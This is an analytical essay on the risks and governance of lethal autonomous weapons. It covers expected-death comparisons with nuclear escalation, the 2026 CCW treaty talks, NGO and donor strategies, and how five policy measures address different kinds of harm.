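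The comparison can be written with three quantities. N is the number of soldiers who die in a war fought by people, M is the number of people who die in a nuclear war, and d is how much the use of machines raises the chance of nuclear war. If the chance with human soldiers is p, the expected deaths are:

- with soldiers, N + pM
- with machines, (p + d)M

Machines save lives on balance only if the number of lives they save (N) is greater than the rise they cause in the chance of nuclear war (d) multiplied by the number of people such a war would kill (M). If N is 50,000 and M is one billion, the break-even value of d is 50,000 / 1,000,000,000, or 1 in 20,000.

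The result changes a lot with the size of the two wars.

| Soldiers' deaths (N) | Deaths in a nuclear war (M) | Break-even rise (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 7 billion | 1 in 140,000 |
| 50,000 | 1 billion | 1 in 20,000 |
| 50,000 | 50 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 500,000 | 1 billion | 1 in 2,000 |
| 16.6 million | 1 billion | 1 in 60 |

Aguirre puts N at "tens of thousands at most", which is too low for many wars. The last row uses the battle deaths of the Second World War. Aguirre argues that a conventional war large enough to change his conclusion would probably become nuclear. This is reasonable for a war between nuclear powers, but not for one like the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s, in which neither side had nuclear weapons and hundreds of thousands of people died.

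The formula also overstates the machines' benefit in one respect, because it assumes they replace every soldier and the number of wars stays the same. If the machines halved the deaths in each war but the number of wars doubled, total deaths would not fall, even if d were zero.

The largest uncertainty is whether d is positive. Suppose an analyst thinks that autonomous weapons will change the chance of nuclear war by 1 in 1,000 but isn't sure in which direction. If she is 52.5% confident that the chance will rise, the expected rise is (0.525 − 0.475) / 1,000, or 1 in 20,000. With N at 50,000 and M at one billion, she should replace the soldiers unless she is more confident than that. No war game or simulation can distinguish 52% from 53%. If she is 70% confident, the expected nuclear deaths are eight times the number of soldiers saved, and she should clearly keep the soldiers. The calculation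 shows why the effect on nuclear war matters so much, but she still needs an argument about its direction.

### The sceptics' case

In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) argues that military AI has no single effect on deterrence (preventing an attack through a credible threat). She cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who compares AI to electricity, a general technology built into many others. The comparison suggests that whether AI causes war is too broad a question to have one answer.

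Several features of AI could make war either more or less likely. Autonomous forces may make a threat to retaliate more believable, because the enemy can't count on a leader losing his nerve. But deterrence also requires the enemy to expect that it will be left alone if it backs down, and it may doubt that its rival can call the machines off. Speed also makes threats more believable and weakens this reassurance. Better information could prevent wars that begin because one side misjudges the other, if the software is reliable.

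The disagreement is clearest over nuclear submarines and mobile missiles. Maas and colleagues worry that AI will help states find these weapons, which would make a first strike tempting. Edward Geist, whom Lonergan cites, expects AI to make deception more effective. If decoys and false signals improve faster than sensors, each side will be less sure that it could destroy the other's missiles, and nuclear deterrence may hold. Which effect is stronger depends on how well the particular sensors and decoys perform, which armed forces keep secret.

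Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay expect AI to help most with planning, organisation and logistics, and not to replace human judgement in the confusion of war. If they are right, several of the pathways to war will matter less than those who warn about them fear. Even so, an army that can supply its troops more efficiently may be readier to fight.

Lonergan's essay is a set of propositions to test, so it can't show that d is negative or zero, but it does show that supporters of the escalation argument can't simply assume d is positive. The case for a positive d seems stronger for some uses than others. Drones that follow missile submarines give their owner a reason to strike and their target a reason to fear a strike, whereas logistics software has no obvious connection to nuclear use.

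### When precision and restraint conflict

Simmons-Edler and colleagues assume that autonomous weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than conventional forces do. They consider this assumption optimistic, but they still predict more conflict, because their argument depends on the weapons reducing the attacker's own losses. Better weapons would make the problem worse by saving more of the attacker's soldiers.

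A more precise weapon could therefore both reduce humanitarian harm and raise strategic risk. Suppose a country fights one war a decade and each war kills 10,000 civilians. New weapons halve the civilian deaths per war, but leaders now fight three wars every two decades instead of two. Civilian deaths fall from 10,000 to 7,500 a decade. If each war has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a nuclear war that kills 50 million people, expected nuclear deaths rise from 50,000 to 75,000 a decade. A humanitarian group that counted civilian deaths in the wars themselves would correctly report an improvement, even though total expected deaths had risen.

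Leaders might be more reluctant to use weapons that often killed bystanders, though nobody would choose inaccurate weapons for that reason. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want armies to keep a meaningful number of people on the battlefield, partly so that the risk of losing soldiers creates political pressure against attacking. But a government would struggle to explain to a dead soldier's family that it could have sent a machine and sent a person so that voters would notice the war. The risk also doesn't deter leaders who don't care how many soldiers die or who can hide the number.

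Greater accuracy in nuclear warning involves no such conflict, at least while people keep checking the result. Software that raised fewer false alarms without missing real attacks would make an accidental war less likely, and it wouldn't make an invasion easier. The danger of a false warning also doesn't depend on earlier harm. The software could misread its sensors in a year when no army had fired an autonomous weapon and no drone had killed a civilian. Preventing battlefield incidents would make leaders less likely to believe the false warning, but it wouldn't prevent the software error.

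## What the classification changes in law, policy and funding

A foreign ministry that wants to prevent both the farmer's death and the false nuclear warning has to decide whether one measure can do both. If mistaken strikes can set off larger wars, officials can credit a rule that prevents the strikes with some protection against the wars too. If the two harms have separate causes, the same rule may not reduce the danger of nuclear war. The ministry then needs a second measure, probably negotiated with different countries. If officials rank the harms by expected deaths, they may decide that the first measure isn't worth their diplomats' time.

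### The 2026 treaty talks

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

An expert group of these states, the GGE on LAWS, spent three years drafting "elements" of an instrument on autonomous weapons. The group's understanding was that no part of the text had consensus until the whole text did, so any state could reopen any phrase until the end. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

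In the report, the states describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirm that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and include restrictions on systems that can't comply. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also reports that the group removed references to design, development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for the removals. The group also narrowed the scope from all international law to international humanitarian law.

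Some of these cuts affect particular levels of harm. Humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict. If a government used autonomous weapons to murder a minority in peacetime, it would be committing crimes against humanity, but a treaty limited to humanitarian law might add nothing. This gap is serious because autonomous weapons are probably most likely to kill a million people when a government attacks people it already controls. Traceability, which means keeping records of who or what chose a target, might have settled the dispute over Libya.

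In October the General Assembly's First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament, approved a resolution calling for states to negotiate an instrument. According to Anews, the ICRC said 163 states supported the resolution. Such resolutions are recommendations. The convention has only 128 parties, so at least 35 of those states have no vote in Geneva.

The convention's Review Conference opened there on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). The conference was due to end on 20 November but ran until after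 four the next morning, and negotiators argued for hours over a few words.

Some countries objected to "negotiate", one of the disputed words, and the conference settled on "elaborate", as its president, Julien Thöni, explained in The Times of Israel's *Countries at Geneva conference open path to pact on ‘killer robots’*. The mandate is for an expert group to elaborate an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over two years and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. States have therefore promised to work on a text without committing to accept it as law.

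Thöni expects the work to separate weapons that humanitarian law can forbid from weapons that states can only regulate. This also classifies weapons by kind, based on whether people can use them lawfully. A drone that shadows a nuclear submarine without firing might easily pass this test, although it could do more than most weapons to start a war.

### The case for a treaty on present harms

Four days before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots asked states for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. In their joint statement, they warn of unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and lost accountability. They also refer to "existential dangers" but do not explain how autonomous weapons might lead to extinction. They may mean the phrase loosely. If they mean it literally, they need an argument like those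 about nuclear escalation or loss of control, and a protocol on conventional weapons would not cover nuclear warning software.

The campaigns can make a good case without that phrase, though. People can agree that murdering civilians is wrong, and that a commander should know what his weapon will attack, without agreeing on the probability of nuclear war or the value of future generations. A rule against weapons that seek out and attack people would also remove some of the means for a massacre. Its supporters can therefore leave open the question of a single scale.

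They also argue for acting early, because governments will fight much harder to keep a weapon once their soldiers depend on it. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had used them widely, so hardly any army had to give up something it relied on. The ICRC's paper for the conference, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), describes autonomous weapons as already in use and spreading fast. If so, a ban becomes harder to achieve every year. The UN human rights office adds that armed groups and criminals could increasingly get hold of weapons that target people unless states prohibit them, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

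The Red Cross proposal would ban two kinds of autonomous weapons, those that target people directly and those whose effects are too unpredictable, and would restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots wants much the same, except that its second ban covers weapons that people cannot meaningfully control.

The claim of urgency is the weak point, at least in some versions. *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) quotes the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, as saying after the conference that slaughterbots "are killing innocent civilians". Drones are certainly killing civilians, but people steered most of those in Ukraine, and nobody has published good evidence of how many victims a machine selected. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover most of the documented deaths. The argument about timing is stronger because it doesn't depend on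 these deaths.

### The case for agreements among the main powers

Donors received nearly the opposite advice in 2022, from Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*. In outline, the argument is:

1. The key problem with military AI is that it could make great-power war, nuclear war and accidents with advanced AI more likely.
2. The largest organisations in the field work mostly on humanitarian issues, so few people study these strategic risks, and those who do receive less money.
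3. A formal ban on autonomous weapons is not the most achievable solution.
4. Confidence-building measures have a record of regulating militarily useful technologies.
5. A donor therefore does more good by funding strategic research and such measures, starting with the few states most likely to build and use the weapons.

Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and advance notice of exercises, let rivals reassure each other without giving up weapons. In June 1967 Israeli aircraft attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, apparently by mistake. The United States sent planes towards the ship, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet officers watching the planes would have had to guess their purpose, though nobody can prove that it prevented anything.

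The Geneva conference gives the third step some support, since two of the states that matter most resisted binding rules. Those states would also have to agree to confidence-building measures, but a government that refuses to give up a weapon may still accept a hotline, because it can do so without giving up any weapons.

The first step is the most disputed. It relies on a common measure, such as expected deaths, and on AI making war more likely overall, which sceptics such as Lonergan think nobody has established. The second step also needs care, because a problem can be neglected when extra money wouldn't help much, for example if the evidence is classified. Founders Pledge does suggest that money could pay for more researchers, which the field lacks.

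Even if every step of the argument is right, its conclusion is only about where the next donation should go. If humanitarian groups already have a hundred staff and only five people study automated warning systems, a sixth researcher may be more useful than a hundred-and-first staff member. That wouldn't mean the hundred should stop. A government can also support a treaty and a hotline at the same time, so it has less need to choose between them than a small foundation does.

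Concentrating on a few powers leaves some people unprotected. An agreement between the United States and China would do little for shoppers at a Sudanese market, because their attackers would not be parties to it. Founders Pledge could answer that a ban would also do little for them if a pilot is steering the drone that attacks them.

### Weapons rules as a precedent

The Future of Life Institute also wants a treaty as preparation for governing artificial general intelligence. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Aguirre calls the governance of autonomous weapons a "dry-run" for this, and argues that rival governments and their armed forces will have to cooperate on advanced AI. The institutions for such cooperation will take time to build. Existing bodies that deal with AI, such as the OECD, leave out military questions because agreement is easier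 without them.

Aguirre finds many parallels between autonomous weapons and advanced AI in general. With both, states are tempted to race because losing is risky, even though winning may be ruinous. Secrecy is likely, and the danger comes first from systems that work badly and later from systems that work well. He also describes a dilemma about obedience. A weapon that can refuse an illegal order might also refuse a legal one, so nobody fully controls it. If it can never refuse, an officer can order a massacre without worrying that soldiers will disobey. Designers of advanced AI face a version of the same choice.

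In 2020 he thought weapons would be the easiest case, since most AI researchers opposed an arms race in them, the public disliked them, and no strong interest group was pushing for them. The last reason is now much weaker, because armies buy attack drones by the million and companies sell the software that guides them.

If Aguirre is right, regulating less severe harms could also reduce the risk of more severe ones. Under a treaty on small drones, governments could learn to check each other's software, which could lower the risk from advanced AI even if no drone ever contributed to a catastrophe. Drones would be good practice because inspectors would have to rely on their code or logs. The expert group's decision to drop traceability therefore weakens both the treaty and its value as a precedent for advanced AI.

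The history of other treaties suggests that a precedent mainly influences the states that took part. In 1997 a group of governments frustrated with the CCW agreed a ban on anti-personnel landmines outside it. Many of them did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

This is a problem for the institute's current advice. Tegmark wants frustrated states to take the issue to another assembly, where no single country could block a treaty. The treaty might well be stronger, but without the United States and China, whose companies build most of the world's advanced AI, it would be poor practice for governing that technology. States might learn more about how to do that from a weaker agreement that both countries accepted.

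The choice is different for present victims, because a treaty can change the behaviour of states that never join. The United States used almost no anti-personnel mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, although it refused to join the treaty banning them. But it sent such mines to Ukraine in 2024, and five European countries that border Russia decided to leave the treaty in 2025. A country that fears invasion may abandon a humanitarian rule when following it would weaken its defence.

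### Five measures tested against the levels

The table compares five measures with four kinds of harm, assuming that the states concerned adopt each measure and mostly obey it.

| Measure | Mistaken strikes on civilians | Massacre by swarm | War between major powers, including nuclear war | Loss of control over AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on weapons that target people | Partly | Yes, by limiting supply | Hardly | Slightly |
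| Ban on unpredictable weapons | Yes, for autonomous weapons | Only if the swarm is unpredictable | Partly: clashes between machines | Partly: weapons, but not planning software |
| Human control of nuclear launch | No | No | Partly: automated launch, but not false warnings | Partly: keeps one kind of weapon out of reach |
| Incident hotlines | Hardly | No | Yes, for accidents and misunderstandings | Hardly |
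| Testing standards | Yes, for software errors | No, and they could help the attacker | Partly: warning software | Partly: a system could pass and still fail later |

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people, but this would not protect the farmer, because the drone was looking for a vehicle. He would be better protected by a less publicised part of the proposal, which since 2021 has called for confining other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and to places without civilians. A pickup is not military by nature, and the farmer is a civilian. Neither the ban nor these limits would cover Lavender or Maven, which propose targets for people to approve.

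If most governments obey a ban, fewer factories will make the weapons and fewer stockpiles will exist from which they can leak, though a treaty won't deter someone who plans to murder several thousand people. A ban is difficult to apply because a drone built to find trucks may need little more than new software to find people, so a legal stockpile could become illegal within days.

The ban on unpredictable weapons would cover swarms whose members interact in ways nobody can foresee, and it might prevent some of the fast clashes between machines that could widen a war. It would not stop a regime from using drones that kill exactly the people on its list, because those drones are predictable. The ban on targeting people would cover this case, which is a good reason for the Red Cross to want both. The expert group removed predictability, among other terms, in September, so supporters of the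 ban on unpredictable weapons will have to argue for it again.

A rule requiring human control of nuclear launch would prohibit a machine from launching by itself. It would not prevent an AI-caused nuclear war in the false-warning case, where human leaders order the launch and tens of millions of people die even though the rule is obeyed. The rule also would not have protected Petrov's job, which was to judge a warning, not to order a launch. A government could automate his post completely and still say truthfully that a person controls its missiles. A better rule would also require people to check each warning against a second, independent source.

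A hotline lets leaders who see missiles on a screen ask the other side what is happening. In the invented chain of events from the start, one mistaken strike in 10,000 ended in nuclear war. A hotline that halved the chance of leaders acting on a false alarm would cut that to one in 20,000. Halving the number of mistaken strikes would reduce the danger from strikes equally, but false alarms also happen in years without any strikes, and then only the hotline would help. A hotline works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

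Testing standards could help with both the drone and the warning network, whose software could fail in similar ways. Tests are much better at catching common errors than rare ones. If a program makes no mistakes in n independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. Engineers therefore need about 300 flawless trials to show that a drone's software misidentifies fewer than one vehicle in 100, which might take a week. They need about 30,000 flawless days, or 82 years, to show that warning software raises a false alarm on fewer than one day in 10,000. Simulated data would shorten this, but nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack to check the simulation against. Testing would not help the residents in the swarm case, since it would make the drones better at finding them.

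None of the five measures protects against all four harms, and whether a measure works against a harm depends more on the harm's cause than on its death toll. Tests catch errors that would kill one person or fifty million, but they do nothing about a deliberate massacre of several thousand. An official who chose measures by the severity of the harm would easily miss this.

### Whether one worry crowds out another

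Some critics argue that talk of distant catastrophe draws diplomats' limited time and newspapers' limited space away from people who are dying now. A government can also appear responsible by voicing concern about superintelligent machines while its air force continues to approve strikes after 20 seconds of review. Founders Pledge, by contrast, argues that the humanitarian focus leaves strategic threats neglected.

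The closest evidence comes from research on AI in general. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Most participants considered immediate harms the more serious concern.

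That counts against the simplest version of the distraction claim. It doesn't settle the matter for military AI, because people can worry about two things at once, while diplomats have limited time for meetings. Nobody seems to have measured whether warnings about extinction have taken money or negotiating time away from civilian-protection work. The reverse claim, that work on civilian harm caused the neglect of nuclear risk, is no better supported. Founders Pledge describes how effort is divided but doesn't show this cause, and donors to the campaign against killer robots might otherwise have given to famine relief rather than to work on nuclear risk.

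Whether warnings about catastrophe take money away from protecting civilians depends largely on whether total funding is fixed. Suppose donors give $10 million a year to work on military AI, and 80% of it, or $8 million, goes to protecting civilians. If the warnings raise the total to $14 million but cut the civilian share to 60%, that work receives $8.4 million, which is more than before despite the smaller share.

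The concerns have supported each other in at least one case, though it may not be typical. The Future of Life Institute works on extreme risks, and partly for that reason it campaigns for the same kind of treaty as Human Rights Watch.

The Geneva conference did lose time for addressing harm to present victims, but because of procedural disputes. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, regretted that these disputes had kept states from reviewing how they apply the convention's existing rules while civilian casualties were rising. Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings, according to Cyprus Mail.
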